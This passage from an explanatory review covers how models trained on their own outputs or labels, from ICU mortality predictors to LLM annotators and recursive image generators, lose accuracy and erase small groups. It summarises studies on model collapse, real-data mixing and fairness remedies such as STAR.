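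### When the label is a patient's death

The idea of discarding uncertain examples came from research on hospitals, where a model can influence the outcome it predicts. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that wrongly predicts that an intensive care patient will die. If doctors trust the prediction and switch to palliative care, the patient may die as a result. The hospital records a death, and the next model learns to predict death for similar patients. The record is accurate, unlike a wrong photo tag, but it doesn't show whether the patient would have survived with treatment.

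With the study's starting values, this could quickly distort the records. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 would die and 900 would survive with treatment. A model with a false positive rate of 20% predicts death for 180 of the 900. If all 180 die, the records show 280 deaths instead of 100. They also show no false positives, because those 180 deaths count as correct predictions.

Adam and colleagues simulated this loop with 31,269 intensive care stays from a Boston hospital. The actual false positive rate rose with repeated updates, even though they reset the model's threshold each time to keep the rate at 20% on the available records. The AUC, a standard performance measure, stayed stable for a simple linear model. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a patient who dies than to one who survives, so it doesn't change when everyone's score rises together.

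Yearly updates clearly improved a second type of model, a random forest, when there was no feedback, but a version that was never updated did better once feedback was present. False positives rose fastest when each update used only the newest data, and most slowly when it used all the data since the beginning. The feedback loop was also slower when doctors followed the model only some of the time.

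These studies did not compare groups of patients, but a gap between groups could arise. Suppose 10% of patients in each of two groups would die, and the model's false positive rate is 10% for group A and 20% for group B. With full trust in the model, the recorded death rates would be 19% and 28%. The next model would learn a 9-point difference between groups with the same underlying death rate.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, a follow-up by Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), looked at what developers can do. Choosing a threshold with fewer false positives led to better models in the long run, even if they performed somewhat worse at first. Frequent updates did extra harm only when developers replaced the old data instead of keeping it. Attempts to find the corrupted labels mostly failed, because the errors follow a pattern that the model has learned.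 On credit data, none of the detection methods beat chance. The most effective remedy for the hospital data was to leave out every new patient the model had predicted would die, which also discards many accurate records.

The follow-up also found that large networks deteriorated faster than simple ones when the false positive rate was 20%, because they fitted the corrupted labels more closely. Standard methods against overfitting helped considerably. The opposite remedy worked for GPT-2, probably because fitting the data closely preserves whatever proportions they contain. In the GPT-2 experiment, a fifth of the new completions still came from people and kept correcting those proportions. In the hospital simulation, the model's predictions determined the outcome of every patient it expected to die, so the records contained no independent evidence about those patients. For them, *m* is zero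 and the theorem offers no protection.

Both hospital studies mostly assume the worst case, in which doctors always follow the model and every wrong prediction of death comes true. In a larger simulation by Vaid and colleagues, with 130,000 critical care admissions, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly identifies) after retraining, according to HealthDay (2023). No method of updating the model worked in every scenario.

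### Language models as annotators

Many researchers now train small models on text labelled by a large language model. In *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, a small classifier scored 25 out of 100 after training on the limited human labels, and 35 after training on 48,389 items labelled by GPT. However, the study warns that the classifier inherits the labelling model's bias, and advises users to keep checking it against human judgments.

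As in the nurse example, a language model that always gives the most likely answer removes the minority view from the data. If two out of three people would call each text in some category offensive, the model labels all of them offensive. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides some evidence of this tendency. It compared language models with three human coders and found that the models generally agreed more with the majority vote than with individual coders. The study notes that a majority vote can override reasonable minority readings.

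It is less clear that the lost views belong mainly to particular groups. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) tested three language models on four data sets and found that the main influence on how often the models agreed with annotators was disagreement among the annotators, not their demographics. This is reassuring about whose opinions the labels reflect, but a model can still be unfair to the people a text is about. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites evidence that toxicity classifiers often flag harmless statements that mention minority groups and miss implicit abuse.

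Some language models also overuse the safest label. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label Bengali social media posts. The models marked 95.4% as not hateful, 96.4% as not sarcastic and 65.3% as neutral in sentiment, and all four gave very similar results. If they missed hateful posts, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to miss hate speech too. Combining the four models' labels would not help much, since they make the same choices.

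An alternative is to keep a model's probabilities instead of a single label, so that a text with a 67% chance of being offensive is recorded with that probability. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) examines this approach for statistical analysis. Keeping the probabilities preserves the proportions without the random errors of sampling, but only if the probabilities are right. Earlier work cited in the paper found that they only partly match human disagreement.

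The model that learns from the labels can add its own bias. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), smaller models trained to imitate larger ones that still had some bias could end up more biased than their teachers. Using a larger teacher did not reliably help. These experiments cover only one round, so they measure the kind of error δ describes but not how it accumulates.

Results are mixed when the model being trained is stronger than the one that labelled its data. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained larger language models to predict income from census data, using labels from smaller models. Under ordinary training, fairness, measured by demographic parity, carried over only to a limited extent. It improved consistently when the researchers penalised unfairness in both models, which suggests that making the labels fairer is not enough if training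 the next model can reintroduce bias.

The mix of groups in the training data also matters. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. A weak teacher that has seen few exceptions relies too much on the background. In their theory, a stronger student always outperforms the teacher if it gets enough labels and the share of exceptions is the same in the teacher's data and its own. The advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference between those shares, and may vanish. Adding photos of a neglected group can therefore help less than expected if the teacher labeling them has seen few examples of that group. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved the results.

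A model can also label its own training data, a technique called self-training. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) reports that this often reinforces the model's initial bias in classifying faces by gender. The paper proposes selecting equal numbers of confident "male" and "female" labels in each round of training, to prevent the more common label from dominating the training data.

Model-written labels can also narrow a gap between groups when they identify the groups instead of supplying the answers a model learns to predict. *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) used one model to guess speakers' gender and reweighted the training data for a second model, which recognised emotions. The gap in true positive rates between men and women fell by 29%, and overall accuracy dropped by less than 1.5%. The gender model did not supply the emotion labels,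 so its mistakes could weaken the correction without adding wrong emotion labels to the training data.

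## Training on generated data: how small groups disappear, 2023 onward

A model that generates photos can leave out female doctors altogether, so the next model trained on its photos has no examples of them to learn from. This differs from a labeling error, where a model may mistake a female doctor for a nurse but her photo stays in the training set. The loss of small groups from generated data is the early stage of model collapse, which later destroys quality as well.

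The best-known study of model collapse, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), began as a preprint in 2023. It attributes collapse to three kinds of error that build up over successive rounds of training. Statistical error comes from drawing a finite number of examples, and disappears as that number grows. If one document in 10,000 mentions some topic and the next model trains on 5,000 generated documents, there is a 61% chance that none of them mentions it. Expressivity error arises when a model is too simple for its data. A single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters will generate examples in the empty gap between them, however much data it has. Approximation error comes from the training procedure, which can favour some solutions over others even with unlimited data.

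Rare content disappears first because a model that learns only from the latest round cannot bring back a topic that is missing from it. A common topic may become a little rarer in one round and recover in the next. Content with a share below 1/M is expected to appear less than once in M examples, so it can easily vanish in a single round. Shumailov and colleagues show that if a model learns perfectly and sampling is the only source of error, only one kind of content eventually remains. Content with an original share q remains with probability q and disappears with probability 1 − q.

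In their main experiment, they trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote a continuation for every passage, and the next model trained on those continuations. By the ninth round, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more text that the first model rated as highly likely, but also some strange passages that the first model would never have produced. Performance fell only slightly when each round included a random 10% of the original data.

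The experiment generated text with beam search, which also distorted GPT-2's output in Taori and Hashimoto's tests. Some of the loss may therefore come from beam search, and larger samples would not have prevented that part.

### When a minority is rare

Shumailov and colleagues argue that low-probability events matter for fairness because they often concern marginalised groups. But a minority group can be large enough that random sampling will not miss it. A group that makes up 5% of a million examples, for instance, has 50,000 of them.

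Combinations of traits are much rarer than the individual traits. If five independent traits each occur in one person in ten, only about ten people in a million have all five. A group can also be common overall but rare in one setting, as men are in nursing. Even a widely spoken dialect has many words that rarely appear in writing.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long such content lasts when each model trains only on its predecessor's output. A word that occurs λ times in the original data is still present after k rounds with a probability of at least

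1 − e^(−λ/k)

After ten rounds of training on generated data, the chance that a word survives is 10% if it occurred once in the original data, 63% if it occurred 10 times and 99.3% if it occurred 50 times. How long a word lasts is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data. A group could therefore keep its share of the data while losing its less common names, expressions and occupations.

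### Chance and systematic loss

Sampling error is random in direction, but the other two errors can disadvantage the same group in every round. An invented example shows how different the results are. It uses the Wright–Fisher model from population genetics, which describes how a gene variant spreads or dies out by chance when each generation is a random sample of the one before.

Suppose each round draws 1,000 examples from a model that has exactly learned the proportions in the last 1,000, and group B starts with a share p of 5%. Its expected share stays at 5% forever. In any single chain of models, however, the share wanders until it reaches 0% or 100%, where it stays. To keep the average at 5%, group B must take over completely in 5% of chains and disappear in the other 95%. The average number of rounds until one of the two groups vanishes is approximately

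−2 × 1,000 × [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] ≈ 400

The chains that lose group B take about 315 rounds on average to do so. The chance of losing it within ten rounds is less than 0.02%, according to a tighter version of the bound from Suresh and colleagues.

Now suppose each model also reduces group B's odds by a fifth. The odds start at 5 to 95, or 0.053. After ten rounds they are 0.053 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.0057, which is a share of about 0.6%.

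| Examples per round | Typical change in B's share by chance over ten rounds | Probability that chance eliminates B within ten rounds | B's expected share after ten rounds if each round cuts its odds by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 points | Up to 42% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | Less than 0.02% | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 points | Practically zero | 0.6% |

A group's rapid decline in large samples therefore suggests systematic error. For example, chance would not plausibly explain a fall from 5% to 1% over ten rounds of 100,000 images each.

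*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes model collapse mainly to the new randomness in each round and shows that generating more data slows the collapse. This is right for a model that is otherwise accurate. But more data would not help in the case shown in the last column of the table, where the group shrinks even without any randomness.

Attempts to improve generated data can systematically remove some of its content. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied organisations, such as hospitals, that cannot pool their data and that keep only generated examples resembling their own records. A hospital that has treated few patients from some group would tend to discard realistic generated records of such patients. They proved that this kind of filtering speeds up collapse. Combining reference information from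 several institutions, without sharing raw records, reduced the loss of diversity. Selecting the outputs people like best can also remove content systematically.

### Keeping the old data

Most early studies of model collapse assumed that each round's generated data replaces all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with accumulation, in which each round adds generated data to all the earlier data, including the original. They argue that accumulation is closer to how the internet grows.

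"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" (2024) trained sequences of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. When generated stories replaced the old ones, the error on the original kind of story rose from round to round. When generated stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed the same or fell. Adding stories also gives each model more training data, so the paper tested replacing the old stories with purely generated sets as large as the accumulated ones. The error still rose, but more slowly.

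A simple case explains the difference. Suppose each model is a linear regression with d inputs, each round adds T examples, and the random noise in the outcomes has variance σ². After n rounds, the expected error is

- σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n with replacement
- σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) with accumulation

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. After 100 rounds, replacing the data multiplies the first model's error by 100, while accumulating it multiplies that error by only 1.63. The error grows less with accumulation because the i-th batch makes up just 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error.

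The published bound applies to the average error. In this linear case, the underlying formula gives the same multiplier for every input, so no group's expected error would grow by more than 64%. This limit is less reassuring for a group whose error was already large, and it depends on a single linear rule being correct for everyone.

Accumulation did less to preserve diversity in an experiment with 200,000 photos of faces. Models trained with replacement eventually produced essentially one face, while those trained with accumulation still produced both men and women but no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. Test error also kept rising with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), even accumulation avoids collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

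Accumulating data limits a small group's losses from chance but only slows systematic losses. In the example of group B, suppose each round adds 1,000 generated examples to the original 1,000. If only chance changes group B's share, it typically settles within about half a percentage point of 5%, much as in the policing urn with equal crime rates. If each model also cuts the group's odds by a fifth, its share of the accumulated data falls to 3.3% after ten rounds and 2.2% after 100, and it keeps falling towards zero.

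### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some concern a rise in average error, which may be slight, catastrophic or without limit. Others concern the loss of variety, the disappearance of rare content or the appearance of content unlike anything in the real data. Under another, additional training data becomes less useful than normal.

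Because of these differences, researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. In one experiment, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered it evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

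The choice of definition matters especially for small groups. Suppose the error falls from 10% to 9% for a group with 95% of the data and rises from 10% to 25% for the other 5%. The average error falls from 10% to 9.8%, so the model has improved by a definition based on average error, even though it has become much worse for the minority. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) similarly reports that demographic disparities in language models grew even as their average performance at predicting text improved.

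Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that average error is unlikely to grow catastrophically, because developers keep their real data and the quality of training data is improving. They do expect models to lose some rare content, with much of the harm falling on particular groups, but consider it unclear how much will disappear or how fast. They also note that earlier theories comparing replacing older data with adding to it addressed average error but not the other definitions of model collapse.

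Schaeffer and colleagues are most optimistic about avoiding total collapse, where only one kind of content is left. In the perfect-learning model, the expected time until total collapse is proportional to the number of examples multiplied by the entropy of the original data, a measure of its variety. The 400 rounds for group B come from the same relationship. Applying it to the whole internet, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. This is a good reason not to worry about chance destroying all variety. But it is little reassurance about small groups, which can vanish long before total collapse, and it doesn't account for systematic error.

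### How much real data is enough

Developers can also add newly collected real data in every round. *A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) found that even a constant share of real data significantly reduces collapse. Its theoretical result covers transformers, the networks behind most language models. Two papers from 2026 give more exact conditions for simpler models.

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, consider a model that learns the shares of different categories, such as the possible next words in a sentence. Each round trains on new examples only, of which a share α is real and the rest comes from the last model. The developer cannot tell them apart. Let R be the expected squared error in the estimated shares, added up over all categories. If round t uses n_t examples, then

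R_t = (n₀/n_t) R₀ + (1 − 1/n_t)(1 − α_t)² R_{t−1}

The first term is new sampling error and the second is what remains of the old error. With 1,000 examples in every round, the error settles at these levels:

| Real share of each round's data | Long-run error, relative to the first model's |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 5.2 |
| 1% | 48 |
| 0% | 1,000 |

If the number of training examples grows without limit, the error eventually falls to zero as long as a constant share of the examples, however small, is real. Without new real data, later models can't become better than the first, even with larger samples or data accumulated from earlier models. Keeping the original data doesn't change this, because it contains no new information about the world.

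Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study training data that accumulates over rounds, with new real data mixed in. Their model estimates the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), possibly in many dimensions. For each round, they multiply the real share of the new batch by that batch's share of all the data so far. The estimates converge to the true values if and only if the running sum of these products grows without limit.

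The share of real data may therefore shrink towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough. The acceptable rate depends on what happens to the old data and how fast the samples grow.

| Real share in round t | Old data discarded, sample size grows like t² (Bakshi and Chakraborty) | Old data kept, equal batches added (Turgeman and Tirer) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, above zero | Error goes to zero | Error goes to zero |
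| Shrinks like 1/ln t | Error goes to zero | Error goes to zero |
| Shrinks like 1/√t | Error goes to zero | Error remains |
| Shrinks like 1/t | Error goes to zero | Error remains |
| Zero | Error remains | Error remains |

Keeping old data has a disadvantage here, because past errors stay in the data and each new batch has less weight than the last.

Convergence can also be too slow to be useful. When less than half of each new batch is generated, halving the squared error requires roughly doubling the amount of data, the same as with purely real data. When 90% is generated, it requires increasing the amount of data 32-fold, and at 99%, about 10¹⁵-fold. Turgeman and Tirer conclude that detecting and removing generated examples is most valuable when they make up the majority of new data. They also trained image generators on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos. Image quality improved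 as long as some of the data was real, but when the real share was small, it eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict.

Neither paper's results guarantee much immediate protection for a small group. Losing a group with a 0.1% share adds only 0.001², or one millionth, to Bakshi and Chakraborty's total error, while the first model's total error can be as high as one thousandth with 1,000 examples, so the total could improve while the group vanishes. Their results on full recovery do cover every group in the long run, because the total can go to zero only if every group's share becomes correct. Turgeman and Tirer's result covers groups only indirectly, since a population with a small separate cluster can have the same mean and covariance as one without it.

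More importantly, both theories assume that the model introduces no lasting systematic error. In the example of group B, a model that cuts the group's odds by a fifth would keep its share below 5%, even with unlimited examples. Under both replacement and accumulation, the group's share of the training data would settle at 4.2% if half of each new batch were real, 1.8% if a tenth were, and 0.2% if a hundredth were. Independent data reduces the harm but does not eliminate it, as with labels written by a model.

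### Forecasting a loss from one round

Developers could measure such losses directly by training chains of models, but comparing many settings this way takes a lot of computation. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) tested whether single-round experiments can predict the outcome after six rounds. They define failure as typical examples of a rare group falling below half their original share.

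Their method separates chance from the behaviour of the model. Probability theory gives the distribution of rare examples in the next training set, once the output of the current model is known. To learn how a model responds to each possible number of rare examples, the researchers train many models for one round each, using outputs saved from a few short pilot chains. They then combine the two:

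risk of failure = μ P₀ P₁ … P₅ h

Here μ gives the probability of each number of rare examples at the start. Each matrix P gives the probabilities of moving from one number to another in one round, and h gives the probability of failure for each final number.

The method worked well for nine of the ten types of model tested on simple two-dimensional data, with average errors of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points in the predicted risk. The average error was 16.4 points for the tenth, a standard version of the image-generation method DDIM. Its output drifted further from the data in every round, so the one-round experiments were a poor guide to later rounds.

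An experiment with pictures of clothing shows why the researchers track typical examples separately. The original mix was 80% T-shirts and 20% bags. Each round used 128 pictures, 72 of them real, and the researchers randomly altered the generated ones before reusing them. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, so an audit that only counted bags would have found no loss. But the share of typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level, compared with 82% without the alterations. The alterations had turned some T-shirts into pictures that the classifier took for bags, and had made real-looking bags less typical.

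The forecast put the risk of failure in this setting at 34.6%, close to the observed 35.4%. Assuming that each model copies the proportions in its training data gave 21.0%. Zhang and colleagues also found that the one-round experiments must include the same alterations as the real process, because experiments without them predicted a risk of 8.8%.

The evidence comes from very small data sets and a single pair of clothing types, so it does not show that the method would work for a large image or language model. Developers would also have to choose a group and define its typical members in advance, so the forecast would not cover a group they had not thought to track.

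## Image models: fairness across chains of generators and classifiers, 2024 onward

A developer who collects pictures from the web can pick up both generated images and model-written labels. Wyllie and colleagues treated both as forms of model-induced distribution shift and studied how the two feedback loops interact.

### Two kinds of chain

Both designs start with three models trained on real data: a generator, a classifier that supplies labels, and a classifier that identifies which group a picture belongs to.

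In the first design, only the labels deteriorate, because every round uses new pictures from the same generator. The first classifier in the chain learns from the original labelling classifier's labels, and each later one learns from labels from the classifier before it.

In the second design, the generators form a chain too. Each generator learns only from its predecessor's pictures, and a new classifier learns from each generator's output. Either the previous classifier labels the pictures (chained labels) or, for comparison, the original labelling classifier does so in every round (fixed labels).

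The researchers used two datasets of digits and two of faces. They coloured each digit green or red to create artificial groups. The classifier had to tell low digits (0–4) from high ones (5–9), and one of these classes counted as the favourable outcome. Green digits made up 70% of the favourable class and 30% of the other. Both classes were equally common in the MNIST digits, so even a perfect classifier would have a demographic parity gap of 40 points on that dataset.

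| | Coloured MNIST | Coloured SVHN | CelebA | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Celebrity faces | Faces balanced by race and gender |
| What the classifier predicts | Low or high digit | Low or high digit | "Attractive" or not | Gender |
| Groups | Green, red | Green, red | Women, men | Seven races, two age bands |
| Accuracy after training on real pictures | 93% | 85% | 82% | 88% |
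| Effect of chained labels alone | Loses 10–15 points in 40 rounds | Loses 10–15 points in 40 rounds | Near chance from the start | Falls from 57% to chance within 10 rounds |
| Round at which chained generators became useless | 15 | 5 | 1–5 | 1–5 |

In every data set except CelebA, the researchers chose the class that the generators drifted towards as the favourable one. On CelebA they chose "attractive", although the generators drifted away from it. Switching which class counts as favourable doesn't change the size of the demographic parity or equalized odds gaps.

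With chained labels alone, the equalized odds gap and the difference in accuracy between groups both grew by about 20 points on the house-number images. On FairFace, the equalized odds gap grew by about 20 points and the accuracy difference by about 10.

Chained generators did more damage, and the damage appeared sooner on harder tasks. It was hard to predict which content would survive. The MNIST generators ended up producing something like an 8, which resembles all the digits laid on top of each other, but they kept both colours. The house numbers turned into something like a 3, and green digits in the favourable class came to dominate. On CelebA, the generators ended up producing faces of women that the classifier labelled unattractive, although most women in the real data were labelled attractive.

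Men made up 42% of the real CelebA pictures but eventually 0% of the generated ones. Even with just 1,000 pictures per round, chance would typically move a 42% share by only about five points in ten rounds, so the generators must have made systematic errors. Part of the fall may also be measurement error. The classifier that identified men was 98% accurate on real photos, but it may have mistaken blurred male faces for female ones.

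### More accurate and less fair

On the digit images, chained classifiers ended up 10 to 20 points more accurate than classifiers with fixed labels, even though they inherited their predecessors' mistakes. They were also much less fair, with gaps about 60 points larger on MNIST.

The fixed labels failed because the classifier that produced them had learned from clear digits. As the pictures drifted towards one shape, it put nearly all of them in the favourable class, and classifiers trained on its labels eventually put every digit there. The chained labels changed along with the pictures, so some information about the original task survived, but classifiers trained on them eventually gave the favourable label only to green digits.

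The original mix of colours and classes shows how these two rules compare on real digits.

| Rule | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, SVHN | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every digit is favourable | 50% | 61% | 0 points |
| Green is favourable, red is not | 70% | 70% | 100 points |

Neither rule uses the shape of the digit. The first has no gap because it performs equally badly for everyone, so the fixed labels' better fairness score is no reason to prefer them.

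### Judging a model by its predecessor's labels

A developer who doesn't know about the loop may test each new model on labels from the previous one. Wyllie and colleagues compared this test with one on the original labels. In the MNIST chain with fixed pictures, each classifier agreed almost completely with its predecessor. The equalized odds gap averaged less than 6 points in every round when measured on the predecessor's labels, but grew to more than 20 points when measured on the original ones. With chained generators, testing on the previous model's labels also gave wrong figures for how common each group and class had become.

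Small disagreements between successive classifiers add up. Suppose each classifier disagrees with its predecessor on a random 0.5% of pictures. Every test shows 99.5% accuracy, but after 40 rounds only 83% of the labels still match the originals. If the disagreements mostly affect one group, the fairness gap grows in the same way.

The solution is a fixed test set that the developer sets aside before the first round and that no later model has labelled. A new test set drawn from each round's data doesn't provide a fixed reference, even if it contains none of the model's training examples.

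However, a fixed reference is only as reliable as its labels. CelebA's "attractive" label records the opinions of some annotators, and many of the dataset's labels are wrong. As with the arrest records behind COMPAS, biased labels make a model that corrects for past discrimination look less accurate, and may also make it look less fair.

### Resampling as reparation

This problem with the original labels motivates algorithmic reparation, a framework that Davis, Williams and Yang proposed in 2021. It aims to redress past harm, if necessary by treating groups unequally, with particular attention to people in several disadvantaged groups. Most fairness methods instead try to equalise a model's error rates or approval rates. In predictive policing, algorithmic reparation could mean giving less weight to records from over-policed communities, requiring stronger evidence before a harmful prediction,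 or abandoning the system.

Wyllie and colleagues illustrate the need for it with American housing maps from the 1930s, which marked Black and Jewish neighbourhoods as bad risks. Banks and government probably used the maps to decide who got loans, which kept home ownership low in those neighbourhoods. A model that accurately learned from the resulting data would continue the pattern.

Their method, STAR, simulates reparation by making each training batch more balanced. It sets an equal quota for every combination of group and label, draws more pictures than the batch needs, and fills the quotas as far as it can. It then fills any remaining places with random pictures from the rest of the pool.

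For MNIST, a batch has 256 pictures, so each of the four combinations has a quota of 64. STAR draws 320 pictures. At the original proportions, these include 112 from each of the two common combinations and 48 from each of the two rare ones. STAR takes 64 from each common combination and all 48 from each rare one, then fills the last 32 places with leftover pictures from the common combinations. Each rare combination then makes up 19% of the batch instead of 15%. The next classifier learns from this more balanced batch and assigns more balanced labels, so the feedback loop now favours the smaller categories.

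When only the labels were chained, STAR reduced unfairness on MNIST, the house numbers and CelebA. It also improved accuracy on MNIST and CelebA but lowered it on the house numbers. After about round 15 on MNIST, the demographic parity gap kept shrinking while the equalized odds gap grew. These measures conflict because 70% of green digits and 30% of red ones truly belong to the favourable class. A classifier that gives the favourable label to half of each colour, and otherwise makes as few mistakes as possible, correctly labels all the favourable red digits but only 71% of the favourable green ones, a gap of 29 points.

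STAR failed on FairFace, where it had to fill 28 combinations of race, age and gender. The first generator produced too few faces of people who weren't white, so STAR didn't have enough of them to sample. The classifier that identified race was also about 80% accurate for white faces but only about 45% for the others, although the real data had similar numbers of each race. STAR therefore put many faces in the wrong category.

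In chains of generators, balancing the generators' training data generally worked better than balancing the classifiers' data. It preserved more of the smaller groups in all four data sets and improved fairness on MNIST and CelebA, with some loss of accuracy. On the house-number data set, the classifiers became less fair even though the images became more balanced. Repeatedly selecting the same small categories can also lead to more labelling errors in them and make them collapse faster.

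Wyllie and colleagues avoid calling these results justice. Equal quotas are a simple stand-in for a decision about who is owed what, and that decision would depend on the history of the particular case.

### How much of the harm came from the loop

In the experiments on faces, most of the accuracy loss happened before any feedback. A classifier trained on real FairFace pictures was 88% accurate, while the first classifier trained on generated pictures was 57% accurate. Ten rounds of chained labels then lowered accuracy to about 50%, so the first generator accounts for roughly 31 of the 38 points lost. On CelebA, the first generator produced too many faces from the unfavourable class, so the classifiers were close to chance from the start.

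The digit experiments are better evidence of feedback, because their classifiers began near the accuracy achieved with real pictures and became less accurate over many rounds. Another MNIST experiment isolated the effect of the labels by training every generator on the original pictures. Accuracy still fell over time because the classifiers kept learning from each other.

All the generators were variational autoencoders, an older and fairly simple type that tends to produce blurry pictures. The face results may therefore be a poor guide to what better generators would do.

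The main experiments added no real images or human labels after the start, and each model learned only from the one before it. Wyllie and colleagues describe this as a worst case, since data from the web would come from many models of different ages. Here, nothing corrects an error once it is in the data, and Taori and Hashimoto's bound does not limit label bias.

The results were much better when half of the MNIST training data was real. With chained labels, accuracy stayed at about 92–93% for 40 rounds, and the equalized odds gap stayed at around 1 to 3 points. With chained generators, accuracy stayed above 84%, whereas the chain trained only on generated data had become useless by round 15.

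To imitate people leaving a service, the researchers chose the pictures for the real half so that each combination of group and label appeared as often as in the previous classifier's predictions. If that classifier rarely gave red digits the favourable label, few red digits with that label appeared in the real half. The chain still remained fairly stable. In this setting, balancing the classifiers' data worked better than balancing the generators' data, because a fairer classifier also made the next selection of real pictures more balanced.

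### Generated pictures with human captions

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tested a more realistic generator on a larger scale, but for only one round. In two collections of captioned photos, COCO and CC3M, they replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the photos with pictures that the image generator Stable Diffusion made from the original captions. They then trained OpenCLIP, which learns to match pictures with text, on about 2.8 million pairs from CC3M, and also trained captioning models.

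The researchers measured bias by gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone. They tested whether OpenCLIP found the right picture equally often for different groups. They also compared pictures of each group with a neutral phrase and one that named the group, such as "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a white person". If the neutral phrase is the closer match more often for one group than for others, the model treats that group as the default. For the captioning models, they hid words such as "man" and "girl" and tested whether a classifier could still guess the person's gender from the rest of the caption. The model amplifies bias if the classifier can guess gender more easily from its captions than from human ones.

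Replacing more of the real training photos with generated images worsened some biases and reduced others, with no consistent trend. OpenCLIP's overall ability to find the right image hardly changed, even when no real photos were left.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The original photos may already have had the same biases as the generated ones, so swapping them changed little. Stable Diffusion often generated blurry or distorted faces, which may have kept the later models from learning to associate appearance with gender or ethnicity. If the second explanation is right, the result is less reassuring, because later models could learn these associations from a generator that produces clear faces.

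The human captions are another important difference from the chains of digits and faces. If a caption mentions a man, so does the prompt, even if the generator would rarely draw one unprompted. The captions therefore continue to provide information about who should appear, and the generator's own bias matters mainly when they don't specify this. The generators in the chains had no prompts, so nothing prevented men from disappearing from the images they produced.

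The experiment didn't include a second generator trained on the new pictures, so it cannot show whether the biases that grew would keep growing. It also used about 130 times less data than the original CLIP, and Chen and colleagues consider the effect at that scale uncertain.

### Chest X-rays that become more male

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, studied a chain of diffusion models. The first model was trained on 5,534 real chest X-rays, and each later one on the same number of images generated by the model before it. By the fourth round, the share of male patients had risen from 53% to about 70%, and ages, which originally ranged from 18 to 100, had clustered around 60.

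The male share rose by 16 points in four rounds. Chance would typically move it by only about 1.3 points over four rounds of this size, so the rise is almost certainly systematic. The odds that a picture shows a woman fell by an average of about 16% per round. At that rate, women would make up about 13% of the pictures after ten rounds, but four rounds are too few to show whether the trend would continue.

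The remedies had uneven effects.

| Training data in each round | Male share after four rounds | Distance from the real age distribution |
|---|---|---|
| All generated | 69.5% | 10.3 years |
| 25% real | | 10.5 years |
| 50% real | 52.6% | 8.6 years |
| 75% real | | 7.6 years |
| All generated, growing to five times as many pictures | 74.2% | 10.0 years |

Using half real data almost restored the original balance of men and women but corrected only a small part of the age distortion. The effect on the male share varied irregularly with the proportion of real data. Generating more pictures didn't help, as expected with a systematic error.

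These figures are somewhat uncertain. In the test of larger volumes, the comparison run with a constant number of pictures ended at 74.2% male, almost 5 points above the main run. Results from similar chains can evidently differ by several points, so small differences between remedies may mean little. The generated pictures also came with no record of the patient's sex, so it must be inferred from the image. Image quality declined steadily, and a method of inferring sex that works on sharp X-rays may be biased on degraded ones.

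He and colleagues also tested a loop with real pictures and generated text. A model wrote reports on 9,781 real X-rays, and the next model trained on those X-rays and reports. After four rounds, fewer than 1% of the reports were unique. Reports that wrongly declared a patient with a serious condition to be free of acute problems had risen from 13% to 40%. Real inputs alone therefore did not prevent the decline when models produced all the labels. The model wrote its reports with beam search, which also produced the most drift in Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, so another generation method might have done less damage.

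### Unequal quality after a single round

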